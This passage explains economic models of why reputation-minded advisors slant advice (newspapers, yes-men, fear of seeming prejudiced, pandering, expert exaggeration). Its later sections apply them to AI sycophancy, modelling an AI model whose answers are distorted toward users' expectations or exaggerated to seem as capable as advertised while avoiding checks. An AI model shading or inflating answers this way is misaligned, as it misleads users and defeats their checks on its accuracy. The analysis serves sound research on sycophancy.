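| 79% | 36% | 22% | 12% |

The slant grows with the strength of the readers' prior, because a perfect newspaper would then agree with them more often and an ordinary one has to change more of its reports to match it. The slant shrinks as ordinary newspapers become more accurate, because their headlines are already nearly the same as a perfect newspaper's. There is no slant when the prior is even, because readers then expect both headlines equally.

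The share of perfect newspapers cancels out of the formula, because the newspaper only has to make the two headlines equally good for its reputation, and that depends on how often each kind of newspaper prints them. The slant would be just as large if only one newspaper in a thousand were perfect.

The slant is limited because readers know about it and adjust. Suppose they know that a newspaper is ordinary. If it were honest, a "guilty" headline would raise their confidence in guilt from 70% to 90%. Because they know it sometimes prints "guilty" against its own evidence, the headline raises their confidence only to 84%. An "innocent" headline still lowers it to 37%, as it would if the newspaper were honest, because an ordinary newspaper never prints "innocent" without evidence. Readers still lose information, because the newspaper doesn't print some of the "innocent" headlines that its evidence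 supports.

### How much checking brings honesty back

A check changes the calculation because perfect newspapers are never wrong. If readers discover that a headline was false, they know the newspaper is ordinary, and its reputation falls to zero. If the headline was true, its reputation rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), or 12.2%, assuming readers expect ordinary newspapers to be honest.

When a check is certain, honesty is the only equilibrium. The newspaper should print whatever it thinks is more likely to be true, and under the model's assumptions that is whatever its evidence points to. For less frequent checks, we can find the point at which honesty returns by comparing what an ordinary newspaper gains and loses by misreporting evidence of innocence, when readers expect it to be honest:

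- If no check comes, printing "guilty" gives it a reputation of 11.15% and printing "innocent" gives it 8.06%. Misreporting gains it 3.08 points (the figures are rounded).
- If a check comes, the result depends on how sure the newspaper is of its evidence. Suppose it started the investigation with even odds, so that it is now 80% sure of innocence. Printing "innocent" would give it an expected reputation of 0.8 × 12.2%, and printing "guilty" 0.2 × 12.2%. Misreporting costs it 7.32 points.

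Ordinary newspapers report honestly when μ × 7.32 is at least (1 − μ) × 3.08, where μ is the chance that readers learn the truth. This holds when μ is at least 3.08 / (3.08 + 7.32), or about 30%.

Now suppose the newspaper, like its readers, started out 70% sure of guilt. The same evidence leaves it only 63% sure of innocence, so it loses 3.21 points by misreporting if there is a check. The threshold rises to 3.08 / (3.08 + 3.21), or about 49%.

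Below the threshold, checking still reduces the slant. For the newspaper that started with even odds, a 15% chance of a check cuts the share of misreported evidence from 21% to about 11%.

The thresholds barely change if perfect newspapers are rarer. If only one in a hundred is perfect, they are 31% and 51%. The thresholds depend more on the calculation's assumption that each extra point of reputation is worth the same. If the first few points are worth more than later ones, losing its reputation altogether hurts a newspaper more. For example, if the payoff is the square root of reputation, the thresholds fall to 19% and 35%.

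They depend even more on the strength of the readers' prior, especially if the newspaper shares it:

| Readers' prior | Checking needed if the newspaper starts with even odds | Checking needed if it shares the readers' prior |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 21% |
| 70% | 30% | 49% |
| 75% | 35% | 70% |
| 79% | 40% | 93% |

In the bottom right corner, the newspaper is only 52% sure that its readers are wrong, even after seeing evidence against their view. It expects either headline to do almost equally well in a check, so the threat of a check hardly affects which one it prints. Checks therefore do little to prevent slanted reports from an advisor who belongs to the same community as its audience and shares their convictions. But the misreporting also does less damage here, because even an honest newspaper would have little to teach these readers.

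### Why both sides can lose

Readers would expect to be right 70% of the time if they simply assumed that the mayor was guilty, 80% if they followed an honest ordinary newspaper, and 77.9% if they followed a slanted one. The slant therefore removes 21% of the value of the newspaper's advice. This is the same figure as before, because advice helps readers only when it changes their minds, and the slanted newspaper withholds 21% of the reports that would do so.

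The newspaper doesn't benefit either. In equilibrium without checks, its reputation is 10% after either headline, the same as before. Slanting also makes its reports less valuable to readers, who will pay less for them. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that if perfect newspapers are rare enough, and the slant doesn't vanish as they become rarer, forcing ordinary newspapers to be honest would make those newspapers strictly better off and leave readers no worse off. If perfect newspapers are common, however, honest reporting would help readers tell the two kinds apart, which is good for perfect newspapers and bad for ordinary ones.

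An ordinary newspaper would gain if readers believed its promise to print what it finds. But once they did, it could improve its reputation by breaking the promise whenever its evidence was unwelcome. Readers know this, so they have little reason to believe the promise. In their later survey of the theory, Gentzkow and colleagues identify this inability to commit as the reason newspapers distort the facts even when their readers are rational and want as much information as possible. The problem would disappear if readers could watch how the newspaper turned its evidence into headlines, even if they never learned whether the mayor was guilty.

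### What rival newspapers can do

Readers often check a newspaper's report against other newspapers. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of competition, one newspaper gets the story first. Its rivals then learn the truth for certain and print their own reports. Each reader sees at most one of these follow-ups, and is more likely to see one when there are more rivals.

The rivals care only about their own reputations. Since they know the truth, an ordinary rival can behave like a perfect one by printing it, and any other headline would risk exposure. Their follow-ups are therefore honest and check the first newspaper's report. If readers have a 10% chance of learning the truth some other way and, when they don't, a 25% chance of reading a follow-up, the total chance of a check is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 32.5%. That is just enough to keep the first newspaper honest if it started with even odds. With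 enough rivals, the slant disappears.

Additional newspapers don't provide a check if the same company owns them all. Suppose its newspapers are either all perfect or all ordinary. Perfect newspapers never contradict each other, so a contradiction would prove that the company's newspapers are ordinary. To avoid this, ordinary newspapers under one owner repeat the first story whether or not it was true. If the company's newspapers could differ in quality, the outcome would depend on which newspaper's reputation the owner cared about more.

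Rivals may also want to hurt the first newspaper, for instance to win its readers. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that this could either mislead readers or help them learn the truth. If rivals can make things up, they may falsely deny a true story. If they need proof, which takes effort to find, a rival that wants to hurt the first newspaper will work harder to expose a mistake than one that cares only about its own reputation.

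The most doubtful assumption in this argument is that the rivals learn the truth. On many questions, a second newspaper has the same kind of imperfect evidence as the first. *Media market structure and confirmatory news* (Panova, 2026) models two newspapers in this position. Neither knows how competent it is, and readers can follow one, both or neither. Each newspaper only wants readers to come back for the next story, whereas in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model a newspaper gains from every small rise in its reputation.

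The effect of a rival then depends on how strongly readers hold their prior. Suppose a newspaper is equally likely to be perfect or right 75% of the time. Panova's formulas then give these minimum chances of a check for honest reporting:

| Readers' prior | One newspaper | Two newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | None needed | 45% |
| 85% | 90% | 71% |

When readers are 80% sure of their view, they will keep reading a lone newspaper even after an unwelcome story they can't check, because they still expect it to be more accurate than their own guesses. The newspaper therefore has no reason to slant its reports. If there are two newspapers and they disagree, readers drop the one with the unwelcome story, so each has a reason to report what readers already believe. When readers are 85% sure, they would drop a lone newspaper after an unchecked story that contradicted them. But they will keep reading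 two that contradict them in the same way, so each can safely be honest if it expects the other to be.

Panova's result seriously qualifies the idea that competition between advisors eliminates slant. An advisor has less reason to slant a report when the audience also hears from someone who knows the answer. But if the second advisor is as unsure as the first, a second opinion may just let the audience pick whichever advisor agrees with it.

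### When readers disagree with each other

So far all readers have had the same prior. Suppose instead that half the city is 70% sure that the mayor is guilty and the other half is 70% sure that the mayor is innocent. There are two newspapers, each reader takes one, and there is some chance of a check. Gentzkow and Shapiro find three possible equilibria:

- *Each side has its own newspaper.* The mayor's opponents read one that leans toward guilt, and the supporters read one that leans toward innocence. This can happen only if the chance of a check is too low to keep a newspaper with a one-sided readership honest.
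- *Everyone reads the same newspaper.* That newspaper is honest, and the other would slant its reports if anyone read it.
- *Both newspapers are honest.* Each has equal numbers of readers from both sides.

Honesty is possible in the last two because a newspaper with a balanced readership can't improve its reputation by favoring one side. If it prints "guilty", its reputation rises to 11.1% among the mayor's opponents and falls to 8.1% among the supporters. If it prints "innocent", the two figures swap. Without a check, its average reputation is the same for both headlines, so even a small chance of a check makes honesty the better choice. This depends on the two sides being equally large and equally confident, since otherwise one headline would please more people than it annoyed.

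When the two sides have separate newspapers, readers have good reason to stay with their own. If nobody can check, the mayor's opponents expect an ordinary newspaper that leans toward guilt to be right 77.9% of the time. The supporters expect the same newspaper to be right only 69.5% of the time, slightly worse than the 70% they would get by ignoring it and assuming innocence. Readers on both sides are choosing the newspaper they expect to be more accurate, though an outsider might think they just prefer to hear their own opinions. All of them would be better off with an honest newspaper. The newspapers move further apart as the two sides become more confident, and back toward honesty as checks become more likely.

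### What the result depends on

The model allows only two answers, so a newspaper with evidence against its readers' beliefs can misreport it only by siding with them. An advisor who can answer on a scale could also exaggerate, and in some models it does.

Ordinary newspapers in the model also have only two kinds of evidence, for and against. In a supplement to their paper, Gentzkow and Shapiro let the strength of the evidence vary but still allowed only two headlines. The slant remains, in a more realistic form. An ordinary newspaper sets a threshold and prints "innocent" only if its evidence of innocence is strong enough to meet it.

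But slanted reports may not leave readers worse off. Suppose the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve and it still points the right way 80% of the time. Without checks, an ordinary newspaper will print "guilty" unless its evidence favours innocence by more than about 1.7 to 1. Readers who are 70% sure of guilt then expect it to be right 82% of the time, compared with 80% if it always printed the side its evidence favoured. They gain because they would want even stronger evidence, more than 7 to 3, before abandoning their belief. The newspaper does part of their reasoning for them, which Gentzkow and colleagues call delegation, and this gives rational readers a reason to want a slanted summary. It helps only if the readers' confidence is justified. If the mayor is innocent, this newspaper is right 71% of the time instead of 80%.

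The model also assumes that ordinary newspapers make mistakes equally often in both directions. Suppose instead that they recognise 95% of guilty mayors but wrongly accuse 35% of innocent ones. An honest ordinary newspaper would then print "guilty" 77% of the time, more often than a perfect one. "Guilty" would therefore make a newspaper look ordinary, even though readers expect it. To match the perfect newspaper's 70%, the ordinary one would have to print "innocent" in about 9% of the cases where its evidence pointed to guilt, slanting its reports away from what readers expect. In general, advisors lean toward whichever answer honest ordinary advisors would give less often than perfect ones. With equal error rates, that is always the answer the audience expects.

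Checks are symmetric in the model too, since the truth is equally likely to come out after either headline. Real checks are often one-sided. If a doctor recommends a new procedure and the patient has it, everyone sees whether it worked. If the doctor recommends the standard treatment, nobody learns what the new one would have done. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, assume that an expert's reputation rises after a risky recommendation succeeds, falls after one fails, and stays put after safe advice. The expert then recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is at least

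loss from a failure / (gain from a success + loss from a failure)

If a failed procedure lowers a doctor's reputation by 20 points and a success raises it by 10, the doctor will recommend the procedure only if its chance of working seems to be at least 67%. A doctor who thinks the chance is 60% will recommend the standard treatment. Having more patients follow the risky advice, and so checking it more often, wouldn't change this threshold, because a recommendation that nobody follows has no effect on reputation. A bonus of another 10 points for each success would lower the threshold to 50%.

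Lukyanov and Vlasova also show that the bar rises with the expert's reputation if failures become more damaging, relative to the rewards of success, as that reputation grows. This could explain why senior experts often seem more cautious than junior ones. In all these cases, the expert leans toward advice that nobody can prove wrong, whether or not the audience believes it. So checking must cover both answers to produce honesty rather than caution.

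In the main model, perfect newspapers print the truth whatever it does to their reputation. Gentzkow and Shapiro also considered perfect newspapers that care about reputation as much as ordinary ones do. The original equilibrium still holds, because a newspaper that knows the truth will pass any check and so has more reason than an ordinary one to be honest. But it also becomes possible that every newspaper prints "guilty" whatever it knows, because readers would take an "innocent" headline as proof that a newspaper was ordinary.

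Gentzkow and Shapiro set this outcome aside as uninteresting because the reports would be worthless to readers. They seem to dismiss it too quickly. It isn't hard to imagine a profession whose best members repeat the accepted view because dissent would make them look incompetent. The outcome does require readers to think badly of a dissenting newspaper even after a check has proved it right. This is implausible where checks are common, but where they almost never happen, readers would hardly ever face such a case.

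## What happens when the grader's own opinion is the standard?

The readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model want the truth, and they treat a newspaper's agreement with their beliefs only as evidence that it is accurate. Some graders instead use their own opinion as the standard. A manager reviewing an analyst's estimate may have only a hunch to compare it with, and raters choosing between two AI answers to a moral question are often in the same position. An advisor then earns a good mark by matching the grader's opinion, regardless of what the grader thinks of the advisor's skill.

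The economist Canice Prendergast showed how this can happen in firms that rely on managers' subjective evaluations. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traces workers' conformity to the firm's need to make them put in effort. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, sets out the basic steps:

1. A manager needs to estimate something, such as the best value for a design setting.
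2. An employee can investigate. The harder the employee works, the more accurate the finding.
3. The manager has a rougher estimate of their own.
4. Nobody will ever learn more about the right answer, so the manager can reward careful work only by paying more for reports that come close to the manager's estimate.
5. The employee may have some hint of that estimate, or may spend time looking for one.

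The payment in step 4 makes sense by itself, because careful work brings the employee's finding closer to the truth and so, on average, closer to the manager's estimate. Step 5 causes the trouble, because the employee can also get closer to that estimate by studying the manager.

### Three employees with the same evidence

Suppose an airline manager is deciding how much compensation a passenger deserves for a ruined trip. An employee investigates and concludes that $300 would be fair. The manager has skimmed the file and thinks $500. The employee's typical error (the standard deviation) is $50 and the manager's is $100. Their errors are independent and follow bell curves, and neither had any idea of the right figure beforehand. The manager cuts the employee's bonus in proportion to the squared distance between the employee's report and the manager's own opinion. The employee therefore does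 best by reporting the average of the opinions the manager might hold, weighted by how likely each is given what the employee knows.

An employee with no hint of the manager's opinion should report $300. The manager's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, so the employee's best guess of it is also the best guess of the right figure. An employee who knows the manager's opinion exactly should report $500. That report earns the largest possible bonus, but the manager learns nothing from the investigation.

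Most employees know something in between. Say a colleague mentions that the manager is thinking of about $500, and the colleague's guesses about the manager are typically off by $112. The share of the distance from finding to hint that the employee should move is

(s² + b²) / (s² + b² + h²)

where s is the employee's typical error, b the manager's and h the hint's. That comes to one half, so the best report is $400.

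Some of this movement is justified, because the manager's opinion is also evidence about the right figure. But an employee who only wanted to be right would move s² / (s² + b² + h²), or 10%, of the way toward the hint and report $320. With the bonus, the employee gives the hint five times the weight it deserves. This ratio is (s² + b²) / s², so the overweighting grows as the employee's judgment improves relative to the manager's, which is when the manager most needs advice.

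| What the employee knows of the manager's opinion | Best report | Manager's typical error after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300 | $45 |
| A hint, typically off by $112 | $400 | $77 |
| The exact figure | $500 | $100 |

The last column assumes that the manager understands what the employee is doing and combines the report with their own opinion as well as possible. Even so, the manager can't fully correct for a hint without knowing what the employee heard.

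A known prior also works as a hint about the manager's opinion. If the airline usually pays $500, the file suggests $300, and the manager always settles halfway between the two, the employee should expect the manager to favor $400 and report that, even without hearing any gossip.

### A bias that all the graders share

Now suppose every manager at the airline tends to set compensation $80 too low. An employee who has concluded that $300 is the right amount, and knows nothing about the particular manager, should report $220 to get the best expected score. The average squared distance from the manager's opinion is then 12,500, compared with 18,900 for an honest report of $300. The employee can learn to do this by noticing that lower figures have earned better bonuses, without recognising the $80 as a bias.

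Scoring the report against the average opinion of a hundred managers would cancel out most of their individual errors but leave the $80 bias they share. Hints about individual graders therefore produce the user-matching lean described in the first section, and a shared bias produces a rater-pool lean.

When verdicts are yes or no, a bias that graders share can reverse which answer scores best. If graders recognise 60% of wrong acts as wrong and correctly clear 90% of acceptable ones, an advisor who is 60% sure that an act was wrong should expect a grader to call it wrong only 40% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1). An advisor who earns a point for each match would then do better to answer "it was fine", and would have to be more than 80% sure before "it was wrong" scored higher. A majority vote of many graders would fix this if they made their mistakes independently. But if each grader recognised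 only 40% of wrong acts, a large panel would judge nearly all of them acceptable.

### Why a weaker incentive can be better

Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to give up incentive pay to keep workers honest. Conformity causes losses even among workers who don't mind risky pay, whereas economists often explain weak incentives by workers' dislike of it. Prendergast also expects conformity to make firms centralise more decisions.

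The airline example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the employee's typical error shrinks with the square root of the time spent investigating, from $100 after one hour to $50 after four. The hint is as accurate as before. The employee now also dislikes departing from the finding, in proportion to the squared distance, and finds an hour's work as unpleasant as reporting a figure about $22 away from it. The first column below shows the strength of the bonus, which is the weight it gives to distance from the manager's opinion, relative to the weight the employee gives to distance from the finding.

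| Strength of the bonus | Hours worked | How far the report moves from finding to hint | Manager's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No finding | $100 |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 11% | $58 |
| 0.7 | 3.1 | 21% | $54 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 39% | $63 |
| 16 | 10.2 | 44% | $68 |

The manager does best with a strength of about 0.7. At a strength of 16, the employee works three times as long and knows much more about the case, but the manager ends up with a worse estimate. If the employee would put in three hours anyway, out of pride in the job, the airline should pay no bonus for agreement. The manager's typical error would then be $50, lower than in any row of the table.

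Firms may not have to choose between effort and honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can secure both. In the airline example, the manager might ask what the employee found and, separately, what the employee has heard about the manager's opinion. The manager would combine the answers using the formula above to predict the manager's own opinion, and pay the employee according to how accurate the prediction was. The employee could then report the finding honestly, because the hint is reported separately. The employee would also still earn more by working carefully, because a better finding improves the prediction.

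For this scheme to work, the manager has to know how reliable the hint is, and the employee has to admit to having one. Some pairs of false answers would produce the same prediction as the truth, so the employee also needs at least a slight preference for honesty. If the employee knows the manager's opinion exactly, the finding adds nothing to the prediction and the reward for investigating disappears. Ewerhart and Schmitz's result weakens the claim that conformity is unavoidable, but employees will still conform if a firm simply pays for agreement.

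Hanson raises a different problem with the theory. A manager who wants careful work should hide their opinion until the report is in, but real bosses with yes-men typically make their views clear and encourage their subordinates to talk to each other. Hanson suggests that these bosses may be showing dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. This is speculation, but the second explanation is plausible, because a manager whose own boss grades by agreement has a reason to want yes-men.

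### Fear of seeming prejudiced

Advisors may also slant their advice when nobody rewards them for agreeing. Cheng and Reshidi (2026) make a similar distinction for AI models in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*. They contrast their own explanation, in which agreement carries no reward, with explanations in which raters or users reward it. Two older models of human advisors also assume no reward for agreement.

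Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an advisor who wants exactly what the listener wants, but might be mistaken for someone with a prejudice. In one of the examples, a personnel officer is dividing a salary budget between a man and a woman and wants to give more to whoever is more productive. With some made-up numbers, the model runs like this:

1. The man and the woman are equally likely to be the more productive.
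2. Their supervisor has evidence that is right 75% of the time. The officer thinks there is an 80% chance that the supervisor is fair. A sexist supervisor would want the man to get more in any case.
3. The supervisor recommends one of them, and the officer divides the money.
4. Everyone then learns who was more productive, and the officer revises the 80%.
5. Later, the supervisor advises on another decision. The fairer the supervisor seems, the more the advice will count.

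Suppose fair supervisors are honest and sexist ones always recommend the man. A supervisor who recommends the woman must be fair, so the officer's belief that the supervisor is fair rises to 100%. If the supervisor recommends the man and turns out to be wrong, that belief falls to 50%. If he turns out to be the right choice, it still falls, to 75%, because a sexist supervisor would have recommended him every time and a fair one only three times in four.

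Enough checking restores honesty in the newspaper model, but not in Morris's. There, the truth always comes out, yet the supervisor still has a reason to avoid one of the answers, because the officer is wondering about the motive behind the recommendation and a check shows only whether it was correct.

A fair supervisor whose evidence favours the man has to weigh a good decision now against being believed later. With these numbers, Morris's formulas imply that the supervisor will stay honest unless the later decision matters at least 34 times as much as this one (assuming a sexist supervisor would care about both equally). It could matter that much, because the later decision can stand for a whole career of giving advice. Morris also notes that the result doesn't depend on why the advisor wants a good reputation, so fear of losing a promotion would have the same effect.

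Past that point, fair supervisors begin to recommend the woman against their evidence. Recommending the man then looks worse, because a larger share of the supervisors who still do it are sexist. Meanwhile, the officer learns less from a recommendation of the woman, so a false one does less harm to today's decision. Both changes make the next false recommendation more tempting. Morris proves that if the future matters enough, the officer learns nothing from either recommendation. Even a sexist supervisor stops recommending the man, since it would damage the supervisor's reputation and nobody would believe it.

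Women don't gain from this on average, because the officer knows it is happening and discounts the advice. The more productive employee, of either sex, loses a deserved raise.

The supervisor in this example is avoiding an answer that prejudiced people also give, rather than agreeing with the officer, who has no opinion about which employee is better. Morris builds on an informal argument by the economist Glenn Loury about communities that shun people for voicing certain opinions. People who share the community's values tend to be the ones who most want to stay in good standing, so anyone who voices the offensive opinion looks less likely to share those values, even if they do.

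Concern for reputation also has benefits. It can make prejudiced advisors tone down their advice, and it can help listeners identify them. If today's decision matters more than later ones, fair advisors will tell the truth, and concern for reputation will have only these benefits. Advisors can also be honest if they can prove what their evidence showed or, in the simple case with two answers, if listeners think prejudice is equally likely in either direction. But few people can prove what led them to a moral judgment, and on many moral questions everyone knows which answer a prejudiced person would give.

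### Advice that has to win acceptance

An advisor who isn't worried about reputation may still slant advice to get it accepted. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an advisor who agrees with the listener about which option is best, but is keener than the listener to see one of them chosen rather than none.

Suppose a shop assistant knows which of two laptops would suit a customer better and wants the customer to buy it, but gets nothing if the customer leaves without buying. In Che and colleagues' numerical example, the first option is worth 1 or 7 to the customer with equal probability, and the second is worth 4 or 6. The customer knows these odds, but only the assistant knows the actual values. Suppose also that keeping the old laptop is worth 5.2.

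Suppose the assistant always recommended the better laptop. If the assistant recommended the first, the customer would know it was worth 7. If the assistant recommended the second, the customer would know only that the first was a dud. The second would then be worth 5 on average, so the customer would keep the old laptop. Knowing this, the assistant would be tempted to recommend the first laptop even when it was a dud.

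In equilibrium, the assistant sometimes gives in to this temptation. When the first laptop is worth 1 and the second is worth 4, the assistant recommends the first a third of the time. Because the assistant now recommends the second laptop less often when it is worth only 4, a recommendation raises its expected value to 5.2, just enough for the customer to consider it. The customer always follows a recommendation of the first laptop and follows a recommendation of the second a quarter of the time.

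The assistant leans toward the first laptop, even though the customer would expect the second to be better before hearing any advice, since the second is worth 5 on average and the first only 4. Such an advisor often leans toward whatever the listener already prefers, but here the assistant favors the first laptop because it looks better *once the assistant has recommended it*. Che and colleagues call this the "conditionally better-looking" option.

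The customer would get an average value of 6 by always following honest advice, but gets 5.75 from the slanted advice. A more attractive fallback makes things worse, and once it is worth 5.5, the customer stops listening. Letting the assistant choose brings the average back to 6. The customer could do slightly better, at about 6.08, by promising in advance to follow every recommendation of the first laptop and a quarter of those for the second. The assistant could then be honest, because it would no longer have to persuade the customer. But in Che and colleagues' general model, where the values can vary continuously, even the best such promise leaves some pandering.

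### Telling the motives apart

Several of these motives could produce the same agreeable answer, so we can't identify the cause from a single answer. But the models differ in what would change the advisor's behaviour.

| What the advisor wants | Which way the advice leans | What would show this at work |
|---|---|---|
| A reputation for accuracy (the newspaper) | Toward the audience's prior, in the basic model | The lean shrinks when the audience is likelier to learn the truth |
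| A reward for matching a grader, with a hint of that grader's opinion (the airline) | Toward the individual grader's opinion | Learning the grader's opinion moves the report further than the opinion deserves as evidence |
| A reward for matching graders who share a bias, with no hint | Toward the graders' common view | The lean survives when the advisor knows nothing about the individual, and changes with a different pool of graders |
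| To avoid seeming prejudiced (the supervisor) | Away from the answer a prejudiced advisor would give | The advisor avoids that answer even when the truth will come out, but gives it anonymously |
| To have a recommendation accepted (the shop assistant) | Toward the option that looks better once recommended | The lean disappears when the listener has to choose one of the options |

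## When does wanting to look accurate push an advisor away from the audience's view?

The newspapers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model chose between only two headlines, but many questions have answers on a scale, such as what a used car is worth, how much to give to charity or how serious a wrong was. On these questions, wanting to look accurate can lead an advisor to exaggerate instead of conforming.

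Suppose you are selling a car that you expect to fetch $10,000, and your guesses about car prices are typically off by $2,000 (the standard deviation). You ask a valuer to inspect it. An honest valuer reports a weighted average of the price the inspection suggests and the $10,000 you both expected beforehand. A valuer with poor evidence might give the inspection price a weight of 0.3, and one with excellent evidence 0.97. If the inspection suggests $14,000, the first will report $11,200 and the second $13,880.

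| Weight the evidence deserves | How far the evidence typically falls from $10,000 | How far the honest estimate typically falls from $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $3,650 | $1,100 |
| 0.97 | $2,030 | $1,970 |

Poor evidence contains more error, so it is more scattered. But valuers who know their evidence is poor give it little weight, so their estimates cluster around $10,000. An answer far from $10,000 therefore makes a valuer look worse if you think it is raw evidence, but better if you think it is a considered estimate.

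### Whether advisors know how good they are

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, modelled an expert who wants to seem well informed. The audience always learns the truth afterwards and judges the expert by comparing the report with it. In this model, if evidence varies continuously, an expert whose audience expects honesty can almost always gain by misreporting the evidence. One exception is a question on which nobody has any prior idea of the answer.

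Experts who don't know their own ability tend to lean toward the audience's prior. Suppose your own guess is that a car is worth $10,000, and the valuer knows only that valuers' evidence deserves a weight of about one half. If the inspection points to $14,000, the valuer's best guess is $12,000. You will think well of the valuer if the evidence they report turns out to be close to the sale price, so the valuer does best to claim that the inspection pointed to $12,000. If you believe this and average it with your own guess, you will conclude that the car is worth $11,000, because your prior has been counted twice.

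Experts who do know their ability may exaggerate instead, depending partly on what the audience thinks it is hearing. If the audience expects an honest best estimate, one further from the prior suggests a more able expert. But Ottaviani and Sørensen found that if the audience expects the raw evidence, even these experts lean toward the prior.

Advisors who know they are weak can also be tempted to dissent when a question has only two answers. Suppose a manager is 70% sure that an employee stole some money. Weak investigators are right 60% of the time and strong ones 90%. A weak investigator who finds evidence of innocence should still think the employee is probably guilty (61%). If every investigator named the likelier answer, only strong ones would ever say "innocent", and saying it would prove their strength even if it turned out to be wrong. Weak investigators would then want to say it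 too. In equilibrium, weak investigators with evidence of innocence sometimes report it and sometimes side with the manager. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model excludes this case by assuming that an ordinary newspaper's evidence is strong enough to overturn its readers' prior.

### Why precise answers lose credibility

An audience that understands these temptations will stop taking precise answers literally. In one equilibrium for questions like the car's price, the valuer says only whether it is worth more or less than $10,000. If the evidence deserves a weight of one half, a rational audience that hears "more" raises its estimate to about $11,130. That is too high if the valuer privately thinks $10,200 and too low if the valuer thinks $13,000. These errors cancel out on average because the audience allows for the valuer's strategy, but it loses the detail in the valuer's private estimate.

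*Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) reports a starker result for experts whose evidence is sometimes informative and sometimes pure noise. At most two messages carry any information, so an expert can convey which way the evidence points but not how strongly. If the audience already leans far enough one way, the expert can't convey even that. In an example with two possible truths and an expert of middling ability, this happens once the audience is more than about 50.7% sure of either. Once the audience is more than two-thirds sure, it won't believe any expert, however good their reputation.

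These limits are so tight because of the kind of evidence assumed. If errors follow a bell curve instead, the "more or less" equilibrium always exists. The result also implies a problem for panels whose experts speak publicly in turn. Each report strengthens or weakens the shared prior, and Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the prior eventually becomes so strong that later experts' reports carry no information, though the question is still open.

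### A company that wants its AI model to look as good as advertised

Cheng and Reshidi apply the idea of bold estimates to AI. A company advertises that its model excels at, say, graduate-level mathematics. A user asks about something else, such as taxes, and can't tell whether the model is equally good at that. Their model works like this:

1. The user has a prior about the answer, which the company's model also knows.
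2. The company commits to a reporting policy, a rule that turns the model's own best estimate into the answer it gives. The user knows the rule.
3. The model sees some evidence and answers.
4. The user sometimes checks the answer, and a check reveals the truth.
5. The user revises the odds that the model is as good at this topic as advertised.

The advertised precision, β_H, is the weight the model's evidence would deserve if the advertising were true of this topic. The actual precision, β_L, is lower. The user assumes that a model as good as advertised would give its honest best estimate, and judges each answer by how likely such a model would be to give it. The company wants to maximize the average logarithm of the odds in step 5, and gains nothing from agreement itself.

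Each answer lowers the log odds, on average, by the sum of three costs:

- *Unusual answers.* The more the model's answers differ in their overall spread from those of a model as good as advertised, the more they give it away. Statisticians measure this difference by relative entropy.
- *Being checked at all.* A weaker model's answers land farther from the truth even when they are honest. Each check therefore costs D₀ = ½[v_L/v_H − 1 − ln(v_L/v_H)], where v_L and v_H are the variances of the truth around the honest estimates of the actual and the advertised model. Their ratio is (1 − β_L)/(1 − β_H).
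- *Being caught distorting.* If a check comes, moving an answer away from the model's own estimate costs a further (distance moved)² / 2v_H.

Cheng and Reshidi use an actual precision of 0.3 and an advertised precision of 0.97. An honest answer that nobody checks then lowers the log odds by about 0.24, dividing the odds by 1.3. A check lowers the log odds by another 9.6, dividing the odds by a further factor of nearly 15,000, so a company in this position has a great deal to gain by avoiding checks.

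Honest reporting is never the best policy, however the user checks answers. The penalty for being caught grows with the square of the distortion, while the benefit grows in proportion to it, so a small enough distortion in the right direction brings a net benefit. Checking could prevent this only if it exactly offset the benefit for every answer. It can't, because the evidence that an answer came from a model as good as advertised grows without limit as the answer moves away from the prior, while the average penalty from checking an honest answer never exceeds D₀.

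In the newspaper model, honesty was restored when reports were certain to be checked. Even the smallest lie meant printing the opposite of what the evidence suggested, so a newspaper that lied would usually be caught. But an advisor who reports on a scale can tell a lie so small that a check barely detects it.

### When users check every answer equally often

If users check a constant share *a* of answers, the best policy multiplies every estimate's distance from the prior by the same number, k. Cheng and Reshidi show that k solves

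1/k − (β_L/β_H)k = aβ_L(k − 1) / (1 − β_H)

The left side is the benefit of stretching answers slightly more, and the right side is the penalty. With no checks the right side is zero, and k = √(β_H/β_L) = √(0.97/0.3) ≈ 1.80. The model's answers then have exactly the spread the user would expect from a model as good as advertised. With a quarter of answers checked, k falls to 1.19, and with all of them checked it is 1.06. If the model's own estimate of your car's value is $11,000, its answer will be $11,800 with no checks, $11,190 with a quarter of answers checked, and $11,060 with all of them checked.

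The same formula gives these values of k for models with other actual precisions and an advertised precision of 0.97:

| Actual precision | No checks | A quarter checked | All checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.80 | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.002 |

Exaggeration is a serious problem only when the model is much worse than advertised and users rarely check. In practice, few users would care about a 2% exaggeration, even though the theorem shows that exaggeration never disappears entirely.

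You can't undo the stretch, even if you know the policy, because you don't know whether the model is excellent or weak. Without checks, an answer of $12,000 could be an excellent model's honest estimate or an inflated version of a weak model's $11,110 estimate. If you think the two are equally likely, your best estimate is about $11,560.

### When users check surprising answers more often

Now suppose users accept answers that match their expectations and sometimes check those that surprise them. In Cheng and Reshidi's main example, the chance of a check is 0.25(1 − e^(−10d²)), where d is the distance between the answer and the prior, in standard deviations of the prior. For the car, you would check an answer of $10,200 about 2% of the time, $10,500 about 12% and $11,000 about 23%. The chance levels off at 25% for more surprising answers.

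The best policy now shifts the model's estimates toward what you expected when they fall within roughly $1,500 of it, as about 85% do. It exaggerates the rest, because moving them even farther away hardly affects the chance of a check.

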